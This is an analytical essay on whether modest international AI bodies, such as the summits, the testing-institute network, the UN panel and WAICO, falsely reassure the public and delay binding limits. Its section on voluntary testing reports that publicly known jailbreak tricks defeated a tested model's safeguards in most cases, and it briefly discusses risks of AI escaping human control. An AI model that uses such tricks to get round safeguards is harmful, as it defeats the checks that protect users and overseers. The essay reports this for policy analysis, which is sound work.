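# Do modest international AI bodies create false reassurance that delays stronger action?

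## What the existing international AI bodies can and cannot do

Since 2023, governments have set up several international bodies and series of meetings to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence. They include the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a network of national institutes that test AI models, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue at the United Nations, and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. These bodies can advise, bring officials together and test a developer's models if the developer agrees, but none can order a government or company to stop developing or using an AI system.

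People who want firm limits on AI disagree about whether modest international bodies help. One camp thinks these bodies make the public believe somebody is handling the risk, which removes the pressure for binding rules. Another thinks any standing body makes a stronger agreement easier to reach later, because the meetings, staff and contacts already exist. A third expects weak bodies to change little either way.

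A *modest body* is an international institution that can advise, convene, report or test with consent, but cannot impose binding rules, inspect without consent or punish. *Stronger action* means binding international limits on AI development, with verification (checks that states and companies comply) and penalties for violations.

### Two claims that often run together

People who complain that weak bodies breed complacency claim both that a body's existence or activity leads people to think a risk is under better control than it is (*false reassurance*), and that this belief delays stronger action.

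False reassurance and delay can each occur without the other. Suppose a survey finds that voters who learn of a UN panel on AI worry less about the technology. That drop in worry delayed nothing if ministers were never going to sign a binding treaty, regardless of public opinion. A standing forum can also cause delay even if none of its participants believe the risk is under control, because it can take up the time of the few diplomats who work on AI or help a reluctant government deflect calls for a treaty.

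Reassurance is false only to the extent that people's worry falls by more than the risk does. If a testing institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, the risk has fallen a little, and people can reasonably worry a little less.

The timing claim is harder to establish because it concerns *counterfactual delay*, which is how much later stronger action comes than it would have without the modest body. The historical record shows only when action came with the body in place. In a hypothetical case, a weak body opens in 2025 and a binding treaty follows in 2040. An observer would see those same events whether the body delayed the treaty from 2035, brought it forward from 2045, or had no effect on its date.

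Years of inaction after governments found a weak body do not prove that the body delayed stronger action. Governments tend to found weak bodies when they are unwilling to found strong ones, so low *political demand* (the pressure that voters, campaigners, officials and allied governments put on leaders to adopt stronger action) can produce both the weak body and the inaction. Likewise, when binding rules follow a weak body, growing alarm may have produced both. Anyone who claims that a body delayed or hastened stronger action needs some basis for estimating when that action would have come without it. That basis might be a comparable problem without such a body, an experiment, or documents showing that leaders dropped a stronger plan because the weaker body existed.

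### The bodies as of December 2026

The summit series is the oldest of the group. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership, and each host chooses the theme. Its most lasting product is probably the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

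The testing institutes formed their network in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The new name omits "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

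The Network's new name accurately describes its work, which is on how to measure AI models. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, it marked the completion of its first guidance document for outside evaluators. Its members are still national agencies with national interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US member, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

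The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two bodies that the UN General Assembly created with a single resolution in August 2025. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limits the Panel to non-military AI. The wording follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The literature review *International AI Institutions* notes that the IPCC's motto also rules out prescribing policy. It also reports a doubt about copying the IPCC model, because climate scientists have rich data, while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get data that companies hold.

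The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all member states, with companies, academics and civil society taking part. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), its first cycle began with a launch in September 2025, continued with months of consultations and a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026, and ended on 8 September with an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. At the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, new co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. That is a modest goal for a second session. The Center explains that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the least ambitious members will accept.

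China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of these bodies and the only one with its own founding treaty. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

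Sources disagree on how many countries have joined WAICO. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, by Cao and Sun (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave the number of founding members as 38 on 9 November. *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين*, from the Syrian state agency SANA, reports that Pakistan's foreign minister had earlier told his senate that about 50 countries had joined. The Chinese figure is better because China hosts the organisation and keeps the treaty's records, and because the signatures that Chinese sources list by date total 37. The Pakistani minister also expected WAICO's board to meet for the first time in mid-December 2026, so the organisation has hardly begun to work.

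| Body or process | Founded | Members | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | November 2023 | No fixed list; each host invites governments and companies | Gather leaders, issue declarations, collect company pledges | A permanent staff; any means of holding signatories to their word |
| Network of national institutes (NAAIMES) | November 2024 | Nine states and the EU | Compare test methods, publish guidance for evaluators | A right of access to any model; a say over release; a Chinese member |
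| UN Scientific Panel | August 2025 | Forty experts in a personal capacity | Assess existing research and report each year | A right to company data; a mandate to recommend policy or to cover military AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025 (launch in September) | All UN member states | Hold a yearly session; its co-chairs publish a summary | Power to take decisions that bind states |
| WAICO | July 2026 (signing of the agreement) | 38 founding members, on the count that Cao and Sun report | Share expertise, run joint projects, build capacity in poorer countries | The United States; any inspecting or punishing role in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs summary of the agreement |

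The leading AI powers participate together only in the loosest of these bodies. The United States and China have both taken part in the summits and the UN forums, which have the least technical work to do. China is absent from the testing network. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article from Singapore, notes that no G7 or EU country was among WAICO's first 29 signatories, and none of the eight that signed at the end of July belongs to either group. The United States and China also announced their own AI dialogue in September 2026, which is another forum for discussion.

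*International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits. No body in the table enforces standards or restrictions. The UN Panel matches the scientific model, and the summits and the Global Dialogue match the political one. The testing network does a narrow, technical kind of coordination. WAICO leans towards joint research and shared benefits. Its tasks, as listed by the Russian business site Klerk.ru in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, include technology exchange, alignment of national strategies, and joint science and education projects.

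### How voluntary testing works

Testing looks more like control than anything else these bodies and their members do. A government agency examines a powerful model, sometimes before the public can use it, and records its findings. The work is technically serious, but every stage depends on somebody's consent.

No international rule obliges a company to give testers access to its models, so access depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and Britain's institute has relied on similar voluntary arrangements. The developer therefore decides when the testers get a model, which version they get and how long they have it. A company in a country outside the Network may never be asked for access.

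The testers then look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In autumn 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested the strength of its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain request may pass it with better tools, more computing time or a cleverer prompt, so a test that stops too early understates the danger. According to UK AISI, the four subjects of the Network's guidance are elicitation, choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping results comparable between evaluators, and logging and debugging test runs.

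Even a perfect test of a model doesn't cover the system people use, which combines the model with search tools, memory, filters and permission to act. Singapore's institute has written separately on how to test such a system as a whole.

Institutes publish reports, and developers summarise outside tests in the documents that accompany a new model, but no international rule requires either to publish anything. In an essay for the Network, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should openly state the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons or the exact tricks that defeated a safeguard. This is sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot fully check a report, whether it is reassuring or alarming. An institute that needs the developer's goodwill for the next model also has a reason to be careful about what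 it publishes, though it is hard to know how often that has changed a report.

When a test goes badly, the institute tells the developer, who decides what to do. When Britain founded its institute in November 2023, the government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, that its tests would not designate any system as safe, and that it would take no responsibility for release decisions. In the Claude test, the American testers tried publicly known tricks against the model's built-in safeguards, and in most cases the tricks worked. Anthropic had already released the model by the time the report appeared, and no procedure existed for responding to the result. The testers noted that other AI systems had the same weakness, so the result was not evidence that Anthropic was unusually reckless.

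At the Seoul summit, sixteen developers pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Where a government has powers under its own law, a test can inform a real decision. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. Evaluators working at the international level cannot yet say what decision a test will inform, because nobody at that level has the power to make one.

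### Soft law, framework conventions and stronger action

The summit declarations and the Seoul pledges are soft law, meaning declarations, principles and guidelines that are not legally binding. *International AI Institutions* describes such norms as less precise and less enforceable than hard law, but still able to have force and be adopted. Soft law can change behaviour because a company that has publicly promised to publish a safety policy will face awkward questions if it does not.

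A *framework convention* goes further. It is a treaty that sets general aims and a meeting schedule but leaves binding limits to protocols negotiated later. States that join take on legal duties, typically to report and to keep meeting.

At least one international agreement on AI is meant to bind states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed immediately. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, with no date of entry into force beside it. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* explains that the convention mainly protects the human rights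 of people affected by AI systems, and that signatories may choose between legislative, administrative and other measures to carry it out. The convention does not limit what AI anyone may build. The EU's AI Act does regulate how companies develop and sell AI, but only for the EU's internal market.

Proposals for stronger action take three main forms. An inspectorate would send international staff into data centres and laboratories to check that states and companies keep to agreed limits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. Binding thresholds would set a level of computing power or dangerous capability above which nobody could train or release a model without meeting agreed conditions. A prohibition would bar the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In the version that the Future of Life Institute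 published in October 2025, the ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

*Escalation* means moving from a modest body to any of these, either by amending the body's mandate or by building something new on top of it. The legal steps required differ by body. The testing network has no founding treaty to amend, so its members would have to pass domestic laws that compel access or negotiate a new treaty, and China would have to join for the limits to reach Chinese developers. The General Assembly could widen the UN Panel's mandate with another resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states on a matter like this, so a limit on AI development would still need a treaty that each government chose to join. WAICO's members could in principle amend their agreement or add to it, but the resulting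 rules would not cover the United States, which is not a member.

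## The case that weak bodies reassure the public and delay action

The argument that a weak body can be worse than none is decades older than the AI summits. It runs in five steps:

1. People see institutional activity, such as a summit, a new panel or a testing agreement.
2. They infer that somebody is handling the risk.
3. Political demand for stronger action falls.
4. Leaders respond to political demand, so they do less when it falls.
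5. Stronger action comes later than it would have without the body.

The argument works only if every step is true and has a large enough effect to matter. Even the first step, that these bodies reassure the public, is less certain than it seems, because people can't take comfort from a testing network they have never heard of.

Political scientists have argued mainly for the link between visible activity and falling demand (steps 1 to 3), and two economists have modelled how leaders respond to voters (step 4). The claim about timing (step 5) has the least support.

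### Symbolic reassurance

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the American political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) asked when groups with a stake in business regulation stop applying political pressure. He studied this quiescence rather than apathy, a common explanation for it, because an observer can see an absence of pressure but not a state of mind.

He distinguished two things a group may want from a policy. One is resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act. The other is symbols suggesting that somebody is suppressing a threat to the group. In AI, a developer wants chips and the freedom to release its models, while a worried parent may mostly want to know that dangerous models are under control. A government can leave the developer free and hold a summit to reassure the parent, and neither has much reason to complain.

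The essay shares its title with the second chapter of Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*. In *a must read* (Econlib, 2010), the economist Arnold Kling recommended that chapter and called the book possibly his strongest intellectual influence. In his summary, which the blog Isegoria quotes, "Outsiders are dazzled by the symbols while Insiders grab the substance." His example was Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up an American agency to protect borrowers. He expected banks to extract money from the public more efficiently once she was in place.

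Congress had given the agency in Kling's example legal powers over lenders, so it was far from a modest body in the sense used here. If a regulator with real powers can also falsely reassure people, the argument applies to binding AI rules too and gives no special reason to avoid weak bodies.

Edelman's work on American business regulation supports the steps in the argument that lead from visible activity to falling demand for action. But inferring reassurance from silence is risky, because a group may also go quiet after getting what it wanted, running out of money or giving up hope. To show that reassurance caused the silence, a researcher would have to measure what people believed before and after they learned of the new institution.

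### Empty institutions and decoys

In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, applied the argument to international bodies. He asked why governments that cannot agree on a policy still create an institution without the power to make one. He called such bodies *empty institutions*, meaning that their mandates leave them unable to make or carry out policy. His main case was the United Nations Forum on Forests.

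He gives two explanations. The first is that governments expect one another to deal with environmental problems together, so none can easily walk away from failed talks. An empty institution lets them stop negotiating a treaty without seeming to abandon the subject. The second is that governments sometimes design an institution as a "decoy" to pre-empt governance. The explanations assume different motives, since diplomats who want to save face may not want to block a later treaty, while the designers of a decoy do.

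Dimitrov has observed such negotiations first-hand, including as a member of the EU's delegation to climate talks. In a podcast interview with Andrée and Katz-Rosene (2021), in *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*, he said that once governments have an empty institution, officials answer campaigners who ask for a real policy by saying they have already established something. He gave the Copenhagen Accord on climate change as another example, and said its grand name could easily fool a concerned citizen.

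The same interview suggests why citizens might be easy to fool. Campaigners at climate conferences can attend the opening and closing sessions, but organisers shut them out of many of the working groups where diplomats negotiate. Journalists come for a couple of days and, in Dimitrov's view, know the subject only superficially. Most people therefore hear about the ceremony and the agreement's title but not how little the agreement requires. This is the best description in this literature of how the first two steps could work in practice.

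Unlike Edelman, Dimitrov also addresses what would have happened without a weak body. He said that if negotiations had failed and left nothing behind, the public and campaign groups would know it and would keep pushing governments. That is plausible, and he knows the diplomats. But he also says that governments had negotiated over forests for ten years without agreeing, and that a large coalition opposed a binding treaty. Continued pressure would have had to change those governments' minds, and he does not show that it could have. His evidence is good on what governments intended and how they used the result, but much weaker on whether or when a treaty would otherwise have come.

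He does not think that every institution without penalties is empty. He told Andrée and Katz-Rosene that very few treaties in any field punish violations, yet most states comply with most of the environmental agreements they make. He also does not consider the Paris Agreement on climate change clearly empty, because many of its negotiators wanted strong policy and it obliges governments to strengthen their plans every five years. He added that some governments could still use it as an excuse for weak policies at home.

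On paper, the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue both fit the definition of an empty institution, since neither can make or carry out policy. Their mandates aren't enough to show whether either is a decoy. A rule against policy advice can make a panel ineffective, but it can also protect the panel's scientific standing among governments that disagree about policy. To tell which the negotiators intended, a historian would need records of their aims.

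### Floridi's governance illusion

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi applies the argument to AI. He does not oppose soft law in general, but distinguishes *iterative* soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from *substitutive* soft law, which takes their place. Decades of non-binding data protection frameworks were iterative in this sense, because they led to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. He classifies the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits as substitutive, based on four indicators he looks for in their text.

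Floridi's paper contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. In the crying-wolf argument, governments call each summit historic and urgent, and then nothing happens to anyone who ignores the declaration. Unlike in Aesop's fable, the wolf is real every time, but the villagers learn that nobody will act on the alarm. Floridi compares this to monetary inflation because a first declaration may carry weight, but the tenth or twentieth adds little. Companies keep signing because signing requires nothing of them and refusing would look bad, and they change their conduct only slightly.

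The crying-wolf argument concerns people who follow AI policy closely enough to notice that nothing happened. Floridi makes a separate argument about everyone else. He describes a *governance illusion*, in which institutions display the outward signs of regulation but have no means of enforcement. Political leaders and members of the public who don't follow the subject see this activity and reasonably conclude that someone is overseeing AI. Such an inference is usually right, as when a passenger who knows that an aviation authority exists assumes that somebody inspects aircraft. Floridi argues that it is wrong in international AI governance.

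This is the most direct statement of the claim that people who see activity come to believe somebody is handling the risk. Floridi supports it by reasoning about how people draw conclusions, and cites no polling on what the public believes about AI summits or panels.

He argues that weak bodies also use up the effort of the people most likely to press for something stronger. Experts and campaigners aren't falsely reassured, but they spend their limited time on advisory panels and on drafting principles. When they then ask for binding rules, officials answer that governance is "already in progress".

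Edelman had noticed something similar in how officials deal with poor and powerless groups. He argued in *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (1975) that when both sides describe their dealings as joint participation in policy, the description itself encourages quiescence. A campaigner with a seat on an advisory panel is in much the same position. Floridi counts himself among such people, since he advised or sat on several of the technology industry's ethics bodies. He thinks experts have a duty to watch whether a process is leading towards binding rules, and to leave when the evidence suggests it isn't.

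Floridi's main historical evidence is the technology industry's attempt to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019. Companies adopted codes and set up advisory councils, but he writes that none of these really changed what top executives did. The EU then passed binding laws. Floridi reads these years as a warning about declarations without enforcement. But the visible failure of self-regulation may also have persuaded legislators that they had to act. Showing that the companies' promises delayed legislation would require knowing when the EU would have acted without them.

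Floridi says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding follow-on agreements more likely. He deserves credit for naming a test, though it has the same counterfactual problem as any claim about delay. The theory also risks circularity. If researchers relabel a declaration as iterative whenever they find that a binding law grew out of it, no example can count against the theory. Floridi's indicators offer some protection, provided that researchers apply them when governments draft a declaration and don't revise the verdict later.

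The test is also more relevant to the crying-wolf argument than to the illusion. Declarations might falsely reassure the public without delaying action, because they might also bring officials together and make a treaty more likely.

Floridi anticipates the objection that regulation normally begins with weak, scattered institutions. He notes that nuclear arrangements were also fragmented before governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. He replies that AI changes within months or years, while nuclear technology took decades, and that the powerful actors who could unify AI governance gain the most from leaving it divided. These points give reason to fear that strong institutions will come too late, but they don't show that weak ones delay them.

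Floridi partly exempts technical measures, such as model evaluations and companies' responsible-scaling policies (promises to add safeguards as models become more capable), because in his view their consequences are built in. Elsewhere in the paper, he lists responsible-scaling commitments among the voluntary instruments that may create a false sense of security. The exemption looks doubtful for institutes that test models with the developer's consent, since the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

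### Why elected leaders sign weak treaties

In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020), the economists Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad ask why democracies sign so many environmental treaties that lack effective enforcement, even though negotiating a treaty is slow and expensive. They argue that a weak treaty can help the party in power win the next election without fooling anyone.

The 2016 working paper by Battaglini and Harstad sets out a simple version of the model. A home country's pollution harms a foreign country. The home country has a green party and a brown party, which disagree about how costly it is to stop polluting. Call the cost *g* for the green party, *m* for the median voter, whose choice decides the election, and *b* for the brown party, with *g* < *m* < *b*. All three would rather keep polluting if there were no treaty. Events then follow in this order:

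1. The party in power negotiates a treaty with the foreign country. The treaty sets a sanction, *s*, that the home country suffers if it keeps polluting.
2. The home country holds an election. The voters know the terms of the treaty.
3. The winner either stops polluting or accepts the sanction, whichever costs it less.

If *s* is greater than *b*, both parties would comply, and the treaty is strong. If *s* is less than *g*, neither would comply, and the treaty is ineffective. If *s* is between *g* and *b*, only the green party would comply, and Battaglini and Harstad call the treaty weak.

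A weak treaty gives the median voter a reason to care who wins. A green victory costs that voter *m*, the price of compliance, and a brown victory costs *s*, the sanction. The voter therefore gains *s* − *m* by choosing green, which is a loss if the sanction is small. With invented costs of 2 for the green party, 5 for the median voter and 8 for the brown party, the possibilities look like this:

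| Sanction | Who would comply | Voter's cost if green wins | Voter's cost if brown wins | Whom the treaty helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither party | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 | Green only | 5 | 2 | Brown |
| 8 | Green only | 5 | 8 | Green |
| 9 | Both parties | 5 | 5 | Neither |

A green government picks the sanction of 8. The brown party still wouldn't comply, so the median voter leans green to avoid the penalty. A brown government picks the sanction of 2. The green party would comply at a cost of 5 to the voter, who would rather accept the small sanction and so leans brown. Battaglini and Harstad explain that neither a strong treaty nor the absence of a treaty gives the government this electoral advantage, because both parties would then behave alike after the election.

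In this model, if politicians value holding office enough, the government always signs a weak treaty, whichever party is in power. It does this even when a strong treaty, or no treaty at all, would be better for the two countries together. "There's a temptation for politicians to just go for weaker agreements," Battaglini said in a report carried by Newswise.

In the working paper's model, leaders facing an election promise larger pollution cuts than they otherwise would, partly to make up for the chance that a later government will break the promise. A treaty can also be weak in this sense without any formal sanction, if the government invests just enough in clean technology that one party would comply and the other would not. Battaglini and Harstad compared the model's predictions with a large set of environmental treaties spanning about forty years. They found the evidence consistent with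 the model but called it preliminary.

The model supports the premise that leaders respond to voters (step 4), but not the premise that voters mistake activity for control (step 2), because its voters know exactly who would comply. In some cases, the option of a weak treaty also crowds out a strong one without deceiving anyone. If weak treaties were impossible, no treaty would affect the election, and the government would sign a strong one whenever it judged that the benefit abroad exceeded the cost at home.

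The model fits most of the AI bodies badly. A panel or forum that imposes no duties resembles the table's first row, where neither party has anything to comply with and the treaty wins no votes. The model fits a summit pledge better, if one party would keep the pledge and its rival would openly drop it, doing some damage to the country's reputation. The model also covers only one treaty and one election, so it cannot show whether signing a weak treaty today delays a strong one over the next ten years.

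### What the campaigners for a ban claim

In their published arguments, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence mostly complain that modest measures are not enough, rather than that modest bodies cause delay, even though they are the people one would most expect to make the second complaint.

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In June 2026, he wrote in the online magazine Persuasion that measures such as the Trump administration's export controls and voluntary reviews of AI models before release "fall far short" of addressing the threat, because they do not stop companies from building superintelligence. He explained political inaction by saying that most policymakers have heard only AI executives' stories of enormous profits, so few recognise the danger or have the will to act. He did not write that the measures made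 a ban less likely.

After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September for slower development, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That judgement is harsher, but it is still about what the measure achieves. In the same article he described that month's public alarm as a prime opportunity for governments to start work on a ban, which suggests he did not think talk of a slowdown had reassured the public. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

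*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) criticizes companies' own safety frameworks, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for judging whether its models had become too dangerous. If that report is right, a company can drop a voluntary safeguard just when it is most needed, and anyone who relied on the safeguard had false reassurance. But the article argues that these frameworks are unreliable, not that they kept governments from acting.

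Other supporters of strong limits are friendlier to modest measures. After world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre called proposals for pacing, coordination and capacity-building "welcome" but also asked for practical solutions (*Statement*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). He would have little reason to welcome such steps if he thought they delayed a ban.

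The British peer Lord Hunt wrote *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as the New Delhi summit met in February 2026, and he treated the summit as an audience for his case. He supported it with the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the summit series, and with a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute about losing control of AI systems. Hunt was thus using the work of modest institutions to argue for stronger action. The obstacle that worried him was competition between countries for investment from AI companies.

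Campaigners should treat an insufficient measure differently from a harmful one. If a testing network is merely insufficient, they can support it and keep asking for a treaty. If it delays the treaty, they may do better to oppose the network, or at least to stay off its panels.

Miotti argued in Persuasion that governments could monitor a ban today because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on huge, visible data centres. But better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If he is right, even a three-year delay caused by a modest body might prevent a treaty from ever working. His argument does not provide evidence that modest bodies cause such delays.

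The argument also assumes that the risk calls for stronger action. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, denies that AI is close to escaping human control and warns that a ban could block useful tools, such as those that speed up vaccine design. If that is correct, the public is not wrong to worry less about superintelligence, and delaying a ban does no harm. The reply still favours mandatory government standards and independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

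### Complacency and cynicism

Critics accuse weak bodies of making people both complacent and cynical. These charges are in tension, because a complacent person believes the institution is controlling the risk, while a cynic thinks it is not and may doubt that any institution could.

Dimitrov makes both charges. He describes decoys that pre-empt governance, which seems to require that someone is fooled, but he also says that hollow institutions "nourish skepticism" about global governance. Floridi resolves the conflict by assigning the two effects to different audiences. People who follow AI policy see that nobody enforces the declarations and lose faith in them, while the general public sees that something is happening and assumes it works.

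That division is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A supporter can cite complacency if a survey finds that people worry less after hearing about an AI summit, or cynicism if it finds that they trust governments less. To test the theory, researchers have to sort people by how much they know before measuring their reactions, and ask whether they still want binding rules. The survey experiments on modest and strong measures are relevant here mainly because they directly measure support for the stronger policy.

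Cynicism can also either delay stronger action or speed it up. Some people who lose faith in declarations will decide that international agreement is hopeless and stop asking for it. Others will demand enforceable rules, as Miotti and his colleagues did when they judged three years of summits and voluntary testing inadequate and pressed harder for a ban. Whether leaders hear more from people like them or from a reassured majority is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by country.

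## The case that a standing body makes later escalation cheaper

Defenders of modest bodies usually accept that a panel or a yearly forum cannot control AI. They value such a body because it could save work later. If leaders later want binding limits, they will have to agree on members, money, voting rules, technical facts and a legal text, possibly in a hurry. An existing body may have already settled some of this.

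### What a standing body could save

A standing body most obviously spares governments the work of founding an institution. Founders must decide who belongs, where the permanent staff will work, who pays and how members vote, and each question gives a reluctant government a chance to stall. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international regimes, the shared rules and procedures that govern a subject such as trade, are easier to maintain than to create. He wanted to explain why economic cooperation might outlast the American dominance that had helped to build it. Because regimes are so hard to build, governments may sensibly keep one that they would not found today.

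That explains why institutions survive, but a weak body can survive for decades without growing stronger. Its members also inherit its rules, not just its staff. If it decides by consensus, a member government that opposes binding limits can block them, and the others may have to start again elsewhere.

A standing body can also supply shared facts and people trained to use them. Keohane thought information was one of the main benefits of a regime, since governments cooperate more readily when they can see what others are doing. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a similar point in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, saying that the world cannot govern what it cannot understand and that the panel's science is available to every government. Staff who have learned to test models with laboratories' consent could do much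 of an inspectorate's technical work from its first day, though they would still need a legal right of entry.

In a crisis, governments can meet through a body that already exists. *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), by Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal, describes how governments facing a problem tend to start with the institution that normally handles such matters. If it serves them badly, they turn to another existing one, then try to change an institution, and create a new one only as a last resort. Decision-makers have limited time and knowledge, so they settle for an option that is good enough, and each step in the sequence is harder and has less predictable results. A crisis leaves them even less time, which should favour existing institutions.

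Yet governments have also founded new bodies quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, whose author represented the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in G20 negotiations, gives several examples, including the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Neither is a clean counterexample, because governments placed the energy agency within the OECD's framework and the task force works from the OECD's headquarters. But they suggest that governments in a crisis need some organisation that can house a new body, and the OECD and the UN would exist even without a panel or forum on AI.

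Existing bodies can also make later escalation harder. *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016) argues that crowding holds back the growth of formal intergovernmental organisations. IPS Journal describes a small example from September 2026, when the UN Security Council discussed AI and many members said the Council's work should not impinge on other UN agencies already dealing with the subject.

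Amending an existing treaty may also be easier than negotiating a new one. The parties have already agreed on definitions, membership and a schedule of meetings, so they can add a new limit without reopening everything else. Governments strengthened the ozone treaties this way, and after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme they widened the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection powers without founding a new agency. But under general treaty law an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a government that dislikes a new limit can often stay on the old terms.

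Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained how soft law can serve as a similar route in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They described legal agreements on three scales: how strongly they bind their members, how precise their rules are, and how much authority they give a third party to interpret and apply those rules. Governments can begin low on all three, which takes less bargaining and gives up less sovereignty, then move up one scale at a time as they learn about the problem. For example, they could make a vague summit pledge precise before making it binding. But Abbott and Snidal did not think that soft law normally hardens, since they thought governments often prefer it for its own sake.

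Escalation also becomes easier for people outside government to demand. Once ministers have signed a declaration, campaigners can quote it back to them, and opposition politicians can ask why nothing has happened. Campaigners no longer have to persuade the government that the goal is worthwhile, because it has already said so in public. This works only where people are willing and free to challenge the government.

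### From the Financial Stability Forum to the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Forum was a small body without binding powers that governments later strengthened. It grew out of the financial crises in Mexico in 1994 and East Asia in 1997–98. At the time, banking, insurance and securities regulators each had their own international committee, and nobody was responsible for the whole financial system. The World Economic Forum's *Why financial regulation is still failing* (2014), by a former member of the Financial Stability Forum, compares this arrangement to a web without a spider.

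The G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, to suggest a remedy. According to Pagliari's *Governing Financial Stability* (2013), Tietmeyer presented his report in 1999 and the Forum first met that April. It brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G7 countries with the existing standard-setting committees, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and other international organisations.

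The Forum achieved little in its first decade. It selected twelve key financial standards for countries to adopt, but left the IMF and World Bank to check whether they had. The checks were voluntary, and a country could veto publication of the results. The United States urged emerging economies to accept a review but refused one itself until 2008. Pagliari reports that American and other officials wanted the Forum to remain a place for communication and coordination.

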